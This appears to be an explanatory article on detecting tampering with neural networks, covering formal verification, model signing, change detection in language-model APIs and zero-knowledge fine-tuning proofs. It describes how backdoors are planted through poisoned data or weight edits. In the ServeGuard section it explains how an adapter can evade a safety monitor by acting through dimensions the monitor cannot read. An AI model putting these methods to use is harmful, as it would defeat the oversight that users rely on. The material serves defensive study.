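# Checking a neural network for tampering: formal verification, proof reuse and integrity checks

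## What tampering is and what a verifier can prove

Tampering with a neural network means changing it, during training or afterwards, in a way that its user did not authorise. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts using example data. Many users download the parameters from a public repository or buy a finished product instead of training a network themselves, and anyone who handles the network before they receive it may be able to alter it or train an unwanted behaviour into it. Reading the parameters seldom reveals such a change, because a single parameter has no meaning that a person could check.

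Inspectors have two main kinds of tool. Integrity checks compare the network with a trusted copy, which the inspector already accepts as genuine. Formal verification uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Engineers originally wanted such proofs for safety, for example to show that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never gives a dangerous instruction. The same method can show that no pattern of a given kind controls a network's output.

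### Layers, ReLU and classification

Much of the research uses image classifiers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network as a chain of layers, each of which computes max(Ax + b, 0), where x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, usually without a ReLU, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. In an example from *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022), a classifier of handwritten digits takes 784 pixel values (a 28 by 28 image), passes them through three hidden layers of ten neurons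 each, and produces ten scores.

A far smaller network is enough to show how the methods work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which stand for pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and two classes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = h1
- score B = 2·h2 + 0.2

At the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden values are 1 and 0 and the scores are A = 1 and B = 0.2, so the network outputs A.

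### Where tampering happens

An attacker can tamper with a network through its training data. In the usual method, as Pham and Sun describe it, the attacker chooses a small pattern, such as a white square in the top-left corner, stamps it on some of the training images (20% in their example) and relabels those images with a target class. A network trained on the mixture classifies clean images normally but assigns the target class to nearly any image with the square. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. Triggers rarely work on every input, so researchers report a success rate, the share of inputs on which the trigger produces the target output.

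Editing the trained parameters can also plant a backdoor, so someone who can write to the stored file needs no training data. If an intruder changes the weight 2 in score B of the small network to 20, both scores stay the same wherever x1 is at most x2, because h2 is zero there. A tester who tried only such inputs would notice nothing. At (0.6, 0.4), however, B rises from 0.6 to 4.2 and overtakes A, which is 1.

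An attacker may also tamper with the running system while leaving the file intact. The answers users receive depend on the parameters in memory, the software that does the arithmetic and the hardware it runs on. An attacker who swaps the parameters in memory after the inspection, or replaces the software, can change the answers without touching the inspected file.

These routes leave the inspector with a question of identity and a question of behaviour. The question of identity is whether this is the network the supplier promised. Comparison with a trusted copy can settle that, and it would expose the edited weight immediately, whatever the edit does. But if the attacker poisoned the training data, the trusted copy also contains the backdoor and the comparison finds no difference. The question of behaviour is whether the network does something harmful, whoever made it. This question doesn't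 require a trusted copy, but the inspector has to specify which harmful behaviour to look for, and a proof covers only what was specified. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can also plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Honestly trained networks also make strange mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker searches for a change that fools the network on one input, and the next input may need a different change. A backdoor looks similar from outside, but it uses one trigger across many inputs, and the trigger works because somebody planted the backdoor in the network.

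Verification depends on whether an attacker must use one trigger for all images or can choose a different change for each. If, on nearly every image, no permitted change to a patch of pixels can alter the network's answer, then no trigger confined to that patch can have a high success rate. The converse is false, because each image may be easy to fool the network on with a different change, even if no single trigger works on most of them. Pham and Sun limit their definition to one stamp at one position for all images. They exclude general input-specific triggers, noting that a proof against those would include the whole problem of adversarial examples and be much harder.

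The small network shows why it is difficult to tell from behaviour whether someone planted a trigger. If x2 is set to 0 and x1 is left unchanged, score A becomes x1 and score B becomes 2·x1 + 0.2, so B wins for every possible x1. Blacking out the second pixel therefore acts like a trigger with a 100% success rate, although nobody planted it. Pham and Sun's method likewise generated working triggers for some real classifiers that they had taken to be benign. A verifier can help establish whether an effective trigger exists, but determining whether someone planted it requires other evidence, such as training records.

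### Input regions, soundness and completeness

Testing checks inputs one at a time, and even the small network has infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier instead takes a property of the output and an input region, which is the set of all inputs the proof must cover. In the notation of Fischer and colleagues, the verifier must show that the output N(z) satisfies the property for every z in a region I(x) around an input x. When the property is that the predicted class stays the same, it is called local robustness.

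The choice of region expresses what an attacker may do. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, list the common ones:

- every pixel may move by at most a small amount ε (the ℓ∞ region);
- the pixels inside one rectangular patch may take any values, while the rest stay fixed;
- up to k pixels anywhere in the image may take any values (the L0 region);
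- the whole image may undergo a bounded rotation or a change of brightness or contrast.

A completed proof for a stated region is called a certificate. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it checks. Soundness matters more to an inspector, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that misbehaves, while an incomplete one causes only the inconvenience of sometimes returning "unknown".

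For the small network, let x1 and x2 both range over [0.4, 0.6], and let the property be that A beats B. The calculations below confirm this property, but it does not rule out the blacked-out pixel trigger, because inputs with x2 = 0 lie outside the region. Certificates against slight changes to every pixel do not protect against a trigger that changes a few pixels completely. To cover such triggers, the inspector needs patch or L0 regions.

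### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU behaves in one of two ways. Either it is on and copies its input, or it is off and outputs zero. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and finding the worst input in the region becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. In the small network h1 is always on within the region, since x1 + x2 is at least 0.8. Only h2 can go either way:

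- If x1 ≥ x2, then A − B = 3·x2 − x1 − 0.2. The minimum is 0.4, at the input (0.6, 0.4).
- If x1 ≤ x2, then A − B = x1 + x2 − 0.2. The minimum is 0.6, at (0.4, 0.4).

So A wins everywhere in the region, by a minimum margin of exactly 0.4. But a network with n ReLUs may require checking 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that some such explosion is unavoidable in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every instance. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether some input in the region produces a specified bad output. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle in logic, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "p or q or r",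 holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up these values for all the clauses. Some input makes the sum equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired gaps in the original proof. The proof needs inputs that are either 0 or 1, but network inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues had added a small group of neurons to enforce this restriction. Sälzer and Lange showed that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1, and replaced them with neurons that compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also corrected the other half of the proof, which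 shows that a solution can be checked quickly. As evidence they use the on/off state of each ReLU instead of the input itself, whose digits might run on without limit. This evidence can be checked with a single linear program.

The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. The running time therefore depends on how many ReLUs can be either active or inactive within the region, and good verifiers are designed to keep that number small. Reluplex, which is sound and complete, extends the simplex method for linear programs by allowing ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily while it repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair fails. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance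 system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs.

### Boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly

Abstract interpretation avoids the cases but is less precise. The technique comes from the analysis of ordinary software, and *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. The verifier encloses the input region in a simple shape and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to represent. The shape at each layer, called the abstract state, contains every value the layer can take for inputs in the region and perhaps some it cannot. If the property holds for the whole shape at the output, it holds for the network on that region, so the method is sound. If the property fails for part of the shape, the network may never produce the values that violate it, so the verifier has to answer "unknown", which makes the method incomplete.

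**Boxes** keep one interval per neuron. In the small network, x1 + x2 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 lies in [0, 0.2]. This means score A is at least 0.8 and score B is at most 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Score A therefore exceeds score B by at least 0.2, which proves the property.

The true minimum is 0.4, so the box calculation's lower bound is only half the true value. The calculation combines the smallest h1, which occurs only at (0.4, 0.4), with the largest h2, which occurs only at (0.6, 0.4), although no input produces both. This is called over-approximation, and on larger regions it can make the proof fail. For a square extending a distance r to each side of (0.5, 0.5), the box calculation guarantees a margin of 0.8 − 6r, while the true minimum is 0.8 − 4r. It therefore stops proving the property at about r = 0.13, although the property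 remains true up to r = 0.2.

**Zonotopes** represent each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that range over [−1, 1]. Neurons share these terms, which lets the verifier track how their values are related. If x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e2, their sum and difference both depend on e1 and e2. This form can't exactly represent the output of a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, so the verifier adds a new noise term, e3, to cover the error. For the region above, the verifier computes the margin A − B as 0.7 + 0.2·e2 − 0.1·e3, which is never below 0.4. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a verifier that uses zonotopes.

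**DeepPoly** (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, 2019) gives each neuron an interval, plus a lower and an upper bound that are linear in earlier neurons. For h2, the upper bound is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.1. Substituting it into the margin gives A − B ≥ 2·x2 − 0.4, so the margin is again at least 0.4.

Both of the finer shapes recover the exact answer here because only one ReLU is undecided. Das and colleagues call a neuron unstable when its input interval crosses zero, as it does here. The verifier must approximate each unstable neuron, and these approximations compound from layer to layer, so the final bounds in a deep network are often too loose to prove anything. Many complete verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the region or an unstable ReLU into two cases and computes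 tighter bounds for each.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best measure of what verifiers can currently prove is an annual contest, most recently reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost and faced 3,618 queries about 553 networks. A tool settles a query by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample within the time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, finished close behind.

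| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 (three tools) |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 (α,β-CROWN) |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 (Vibecheck) |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 (α,β-CROWN), 200 (ACT) |

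The ACAS Xu row shows the progress since Reluplex. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished; in 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query. VGG-16 is the largest network in the contest, and all 18 of its queries, which ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, ended in proofs.

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to difficulty, though. The ResNets are about forty times smaller than VGG-16, yet verifiers still couldn't resolve some of their queries. This is partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these queries for the contest, had removed those that a basic linear-bound method could prove and set a limit of 100 seconds for each of the rest. Transformers are even harder to verify for their size, because their attention mechanism contains more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network. The two in the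 contest have only two or three layers, and each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

ACT's perfect score on the transformer benchmark deserves caution. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. Contestants do not yet have to submit proofs that others can check, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

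A verification method that is sound on paper can still be implemented incorrectly. Tools lost 150 points for each incorrect result and gained 10 for each correct one, and eight of the thirteen incurred at least one penalty. α,β-CROWN had one penalty, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its author blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

All these figures are for single queries, each typically covering one image and one region, and a search for triggers requires many queries. A 3-by-3 patch fits into a 28-by-28 image at 676 positions. Checking each position on each of the 10,000 test images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits would take 6.76 million queries, or 78 days at one second per query. Researchers therefore want to reuse work, for example by keeping an abstract state from a middle layer as a template that settles later queries without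 a new proof.

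## Comparing a network with a trusted copy

An inspector who has the network's file and a trusted copy can determine whether the two are identical. If they have only the file and the publisher didn't sign it, they have nothing to compare it with and can only study how the network behaves, for example with a verifier. Someone who uses a language model over the internet has only query access, which means they see its answers but not its parameters. They can gather statistical evidence that the answers come from the promised network, but they cannot prove it.

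### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An inspector can therefore check a network's file against the trusted copy's hash without having the copy itself.

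The trusted hash has to come from a place the attacker can't write to. If it sits next to the file on a website, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Digital signatures remove this weakness. The publisher signs the file with a secret private key and distributes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

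The current standard for neural networks is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the package, including the weights and the configuration.
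2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Publishers can sign models with their company's existing keys or with Sigstore, a service that creates a key during signing and ties the signature to the signer's online identity. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel, Red Hat and the security firm HiddenLayer contributed to the standard. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

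A valid signature rules out any change to the files after signing, but not tampering before it. Google (2025) describes three stages in building a typical application: one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further on data for a particular task), and the result then goes into a product. If an attacker poisons the data at the first stage to plant a backdoor and the second team signs the fine-tuned model, the signature is valid and the backdoor is intact. Signing at each handover at least narrows down where the tampering happened. The signature also covers only stored files, so the compiler and hardware used to run the network need separate checks.

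Comparing hashes also flags harmless changes. Engineers often quantize a network, storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory. This changes nearly every byte, as does ordinary fine-tuning. Either change makes the hashes differ, just as an attack would. An inspector with both files can subtract one set of parameters from the other to see where they differ, but determining whether the differences matter requires a proof that the two networks behave alike.

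### Why random queries miss small changes

An inspector with query access could send the same inputs to the service and to a trusted copy and compare the answers. If tampering has altered one answer in 1,000, a random query misses the change with probability 0.999, and 1,000 independent queries all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Reducing that probability to 0.05 takes about 3,000 queries.

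Backdoors are far harder to trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3 square of fully white pixels in the corner of an image. If the inspector picks each pixel at random from 256 brightness levels, an image contains the trigger with probability 256⁻⁹, about 2 × 10⁻²². A billion such images would almost certainly miss it. Real images of handwritten digits are no better, because their corners are nearly always black.

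### Fingerprint queries

Queries work much better when the inspector chooses inputs on which the network is close to changing its answer. In the small network, raising the weight of 2 in score B to 2.01 changes the answer on only about one input in 1,100, so 1,000 random queries miss the edit about 40% of the time. But at (0.7, 0.301) the original scores are nearly tied, with A = 1.001 and B = 0.998. The edit raises B to about 1.002, which flips the answer, so this one query exposes the edit.

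Researchers call such inputs fingerprints. For classifiers, *SDBF* finds them near steep decision boundaries, where a small change to the input changes the scores sharply. The inspector needs to see only the predicted labels. Language models add a difficulty, because even an untampered model can give different answers to the same input. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every possible next token and picks one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the token with the highest score.

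Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the parameters becomes almost undetectable on prompts with a single highest-scoring token and extremely easy to detect on nearly all prompts with a tie. Exact ties should never occur in theory, but rounding and small variations between runs produce many of them. To find these prompts, they send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compare new answers with them.

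Suppose the original model alternates evenly between two tokens and the altered one always gives the first. The comparison misses the change only if all 50 reference answers are also that first token, which has probability 2⁻⁵⁰. False alarms are the bigger problem, because three fresh answers from an unchanged model will all be the same token a quarter of the time. To reduce them, the test averages the differences over five prompts.

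The researchers altered nine open models of up to 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. The test scored an altered model above an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best rival test that also used only text reached 88% and would cost $67 a year. The team then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The causes of the others remain unconfirmed.

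Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 such services for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a cost of 14 cents a year. It doesn't identify the cause of a change, though, and new hardware can trigger it just as a new model can.

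Fingerprints can reveal a backdoor even if no query contains the trigger, because planting one by fine-tuning usually shifts all the parameters slightly. An attacker who edits only a few weights may escape detection. For example, the edit from 2 to 20 leaves the scores unchanged on half of the small network's inputs. If the backdoor was already there when the inspector recorded the reference answers, the network's answers will still match them.

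### Testing whether a service runs the promised model

Monitoring for changes doesn't show whether the service ran the right model to begin with. This matters most with relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this with five questions that ask the model to pick from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours, because different models favour different answers. The inspector asks each question 1,000 times through the developer's official service, stores the counts, and later asks the relay each question 50 times for comparison.

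For each question, a chi-squared test measures how far the two sets of counts differ. Suppose the official service returns "red" 700 times and "blue" 300 times, while the relay returns each 25 times. If both ran the same model, the best estimate of its rate for "red" would be 725 out of 1,050, so the relay would be expected to return "red" about 34.5 times out of 50. The squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, add up to 8.9. Two samples from the same model would differ by at least that much only about 0.3% of the time, a p-value of 0.003.

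The method then converts each p-value p to tan[π(½ − p)] and averages the results. A small p-value becomes a very large number, so one revealing question can still produce a high average when the other four are uninformative. If the other four p-values in the example were 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.014. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the inspector would reject the relay's claim.

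Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For each of the four claimed models they studied in more detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But that average includes fifteen substitutes for every honest service, so it would stay above 99.5% even if the test wrongly rejected honest services 7% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

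Legitimate differences in settings are a more serious problem. When the researchers kept the model the same but made minor changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under every change, but the other three models often failed. After larger changes, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A failed audit therefore shows that the answers differ from the official ones, but the relay may still be running the promised model. A relay can also pass the audit by recognising the five questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

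A relay can also substitute the cheap model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case for models with public weights. The inspector runs the promised model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to give each of the service's answers. Unusual settings can make all the answers more or less likely, so the method corrects for this general shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. But when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

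### Proving that an update is small or simple

A supplier may refuse to reveal its parameters but still want to show that it only adapted a trusted model in an agreed way. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, apply the idea to the difference between two networks and call the results Succinct Model Difference Proofs. Both the original developer and the supplier publish a commitment to their parameters. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the contents, and its owner can't change them later. The supplier then proves one of three statements about Δ, the matrix of changes to a block of weights:

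- **Norm-bounded:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Low-rank:** Δ is the sum of at most r matrices, each the product of one column and one row. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, produces changes of this kind.
- **Sparse:** at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

The low-rank proof treats the entries of Δ as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the changes are 1 and 2 in the first row and 2 and 4 in the second, the polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY, which factors into (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y) because Δ has rank 1. The supplier commits to the factors before the inspector chooses a random point, say X = 3 and Y = 5. At that point, the polynomial and the product of the factors both equal 77. If the last change were really 5, the polynomial would equal 92 and the product of the committed factors would still be 77, so the check would fail. A false claim could pass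 if the two values happened to match at the chosen point, but with the large numbers used in practice the probability is below 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096.

The sparse proof uses a similar check. The supplier commits to a list of at most k changes, and the inspector tests whether a randomly weighted sum of the listed changes equals the sum of all the changes under the same weights. In experiments, these two methods rejected all 1,000 false claims.

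To show that the norm of the changes is within the limit, the supplier adds them up with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times and proves that every total is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that the method rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit, but this doesn't fit their own formula. With the settings they give, the threshold is 4.4 times the limit, and a total for such an update would exceed it only about 0.3% of the time. Checking 40 totals should therefore catch only about 13% of these updates. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the norm proof is much weaker evidence than the other two.

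The team also applied the system to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with LoRA. Producing the proofs took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. The proofs took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so the timings are rough.

Shang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the proof's length. Suppose the agreed rule allows any parameters to change, up to a fixed fraction (below a quarter) of all n, and the proof must resist a cheat with unlimited computing power. Then the length of a proof sent as a single message must grow at least in proportion to n. If a shorter proof existed, two people with long lists of numbers could use it to learn from one short message whether their lists differ in few places or many, and communication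 theory shows that this is impossible.

The bound doesn't apply to proofs that only need to resist cheaters with realistic computing power. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, proves a norm bound in 192 bytes for every matrix size tested. But producing the proof takes about 11 hours for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, compared with 19 seconds for the specialised norm proof.

### A harmful change can pass all three tests

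All three statements concern the size and shape of a change, but a small, simple change can do a lot of damage. The edit that raises a weight in the small network from 2 to 20 alters one entry, so it has rank 1 and is as sparse as an edit can be. Dahlem and Vieira (2026), in *ServeGuard*, make this objection for adapters, the small add-on matrices that LoRA produces. They set limits on norm, rank and sparsity that a legitimate adapter would meet, then built a harmful one that also met them.

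Dahlem and Vieira's attack exploits a gap in a safety monitor. In a language model's attention layers, the query and key weights determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, while the value weights determine what information it takes from them. Some monitors measure only the query and key side. In GPT-2, each token's internal state has 768 dimensions, and a monitor on one attention head cannot detect signals in 640 of them. An adapter on the value weights can respond to a signal in those dimensions without affecting anything the monitor measures. The attack used such an adapter to shift the score of a chosen token by 31 times its normal variation.

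Banning adapters that use the blind dimensions would not work, because honest ones use them heavily. A normally trained adapter had 88% of its weight there, and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira ask the supplier to build the adapter so that it can use only what the monitor reads. An adapter is a product BA, in which A reads the internal state and B writes the result. If the matrix M describes what the monitor reads, the supplier must choose A = CM for some matrix C. Any signal x that the monitor can't read has Mx = 0, so BAx = BCMx = 0 and x has no effect on the adapter's output. For example, with two inputs and a monitor that reads only the first, M is (1, 0) and A must have the form (c, 0), so the second input has no influence.

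The supplier proves in zero knowledge that A = CM, keeping A and C secret. For all of GPT-2's value adapters, the proof took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. The restriction reduced performance only slightly in tests on a model with 500 million parameters, where adapters limited to a quarter of the dimensions kept 98 to 99% of the benefit of fine-tuning.

The method requires a public base model and leaves any blind-side behaviour of that model in place. Dahlem and Vieira measured the method only on value weights. Its main limitation is that it depends on the monitor. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check yet responded seven times as strongly to a trigger prompt as to other prompts. The trigger was visible to the monitor, so the proof was correct, but the proof does not guarantee that the monitor will flag it.

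## Proving that a network has no trigger of a given size

An inspector who has no trusted copy, or who suspects that the copy itself contains a backdoor, has to judge the network by its behaviour. If the inspector can say how large the trigger might be, they can use a verifier to try to prove that no trigger of that size works.

Pham and Sun built such a method for image classifiers. It checks whether any single trigger works on every image in a small random set. It then repeats the check on new sets until it has enough statistical evidence to rule out a trigger with a high success rate.

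### Checking one set of images

The inspector first chooses a target class and the trigger's shape, such as a 3-by-3 square. For each of the 676 positions where the square fits into a 28-by-28 image, the method takes five steps:

1. It replaces the nine pixels under the square with unknowns that can take any value from 0 to 1, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.
2. It uses DeepPoly to bound every neuron from above and below by linear expressions.
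3. It adds the condition that the target class gets the highest score. Any trigger that works on this image must satisfy the resulting constraints.
4. It does the same for the other images in the set, using the same nine unknowns each time, and joins all the constraints.
5. It asks a solver whether any pixel values satisfy all of them.

If no trigger satisfies the constraints, no trigger at that position works on the whole set. This is a proof because the true values of the neurons always lie within DeepPoly's bounds, so a working trigger would have satisfied the constraints. If the method rules out all 676 positions, no trigger of the given size works on the whole set.

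The small network from the first section illustrates the steps for a one-pixel trigger, which has two possible positions. The target class is B, and the network assigns both images, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), to A.

Suppose the trigger replaces the first pixel with an unknown value t. In the first image, the second pixel is 0.5, and DeepPoly gives h2 an upper bound of 0.5·t. Score B is therefore at most t + 0.2, while score A is t + 0.5. Since score B is always lower, this image alone rules out a trigger at this position, and the method skips the second image.

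Now suppose the trigger replaces the second pixel. On the first image, score B is at most 1.2 − t and score A is 0.5 + t, so the trigger can work only if t is below 0.35. On the second image, score B is at most 1.8 − 1.6·t and score A is 0.8 + t, so t must be below about 0.38. Any t below 0.35 satisfies both constraints, so a trigger may exist.

Joining the constraints lets the method rule out triggers that it couldn't rule out by checking each image separately. For example, if one image required t below 0.35 and another required t above 0.6, an attacker could fool the network on either image, but no single trigger would work on both.

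Calling a solver at every position would be slow, so the method first makes a faster comparison. If the target's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class, the attack must fail on that image. This comparison can be inconclusive. For the first pixel above, score B can be as high as 1.2 and score A as low as 0.5, so the method needs the solver even though B never wins. The method can check positions in parallel because the checks don't depend on each other. Checks at neighbouring positions repeat much of the same work, and proof sharing can avoid some of it.

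### Searching for a real trigger

A solution to the constraints may not be a real trigger, because DeepPoly's bounds allow scores that the network never produces. In the example, t = 0.3 satisfies both constraints, but the attack fails on the first image because the scores at (0.5, 0.3) are A = 0.8 and B = 0.6.

The method therefore runs the network on the proposed trigger. If the trigger fails, an optimisation program tries to improve it by reducing a penalty. An image adds nothing to the penalty if the target class wins. Otherwise it adds the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, plus a tiny constant. At t = 0.3, the first image adds 0.2 and the second adds nothing, because B already wins there. Lowering t to 0.2 makes B win on both images, so the program has found a real trigger.

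The optimisation may also fail, either because no trigger exists or because the program didn't find one. If this happens at any position and no other position yields a trigger, the result for the set is "unknown".

### From five images to a success rate

A safe set proves only that no trigger works on every image in the set. The network may still have a backdoor, because a real trigger may fail on some images.

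However, a trigger with a 90% success rate has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of working on all five images in a random set. If such a trigger exists, at most 41% of random sets can be safe. An inspector who finds that clearly more than 41% are safe has evidence that no such trigger exists.

Pham and Sun use a sequential probability ratio test, which draws a new set in each round and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two possible values for the probability that a set is safe, p₀ = 0.4195 and p₁ = 0.3995, which lie 0.01 above and below the threshold of 1 − 0.9⁵. The inspector chooses this margin, which the paper calls δ.

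The test keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. A safe round multiplies it by p₁/p₀, which is about 0.952. Any other round multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), about 1.034. The inspector also chooses two error probabilities, α for wrongly withholding a pass and β for wrongly granting one. With both set to 0.01, the network passes when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, about 0.0101. If the ratio rises to 99, the test ends with "unknown". The test also stops if the optimisation finds a trigger that reaches 90% on the full collection of test images.

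If every round is safe, the ratio first falls below 0.0101 after 95 rounds. Pham and Sun report this number for target label 0 on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which implies 133 safe rounds and 55 in which the method either reached no conclusion or found a trigger that was too weak. Counting inconclusive rounds against the network is cautious because some of those sets may have been safe.

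The ratio tends to fall whenever the method proves more than about 41% of sets safe, so a network can pass even if the method fails on most sets. A network with a fairly effective backdoor can also pass. A trigger with a 70% success rate works on all five images in a set with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so up to 83% of sets can be safe. At that rate, the network would pass after about 130 rounds on average.

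The test excludes only triggers with a success rate of 90% or more, so this isn't an error. But a backdoor that works 70% of the time may still be very useful to an attacker. To exclude it, the inspector would have to set the rate to 70%, and the network would then need at least 192 rounds, with more than 83% of them safe.

With these settings, the 1% limit on wrong passes applies only to triggers with a success rate of at least 90.3%, rather than 90%. At exactly 90%, the two outcomes of the ratio test could be about equally likely, although the optimisation might find the trigger first.

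### Results on clean networks

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that they had trained on clean data or taken from earlier research. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. A third of these small networks used ReLU activation functions, and the rest used sigmoid or tanh, which are smooth and S-shaped. The other six were larger and included three convolutional networks and one network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each.

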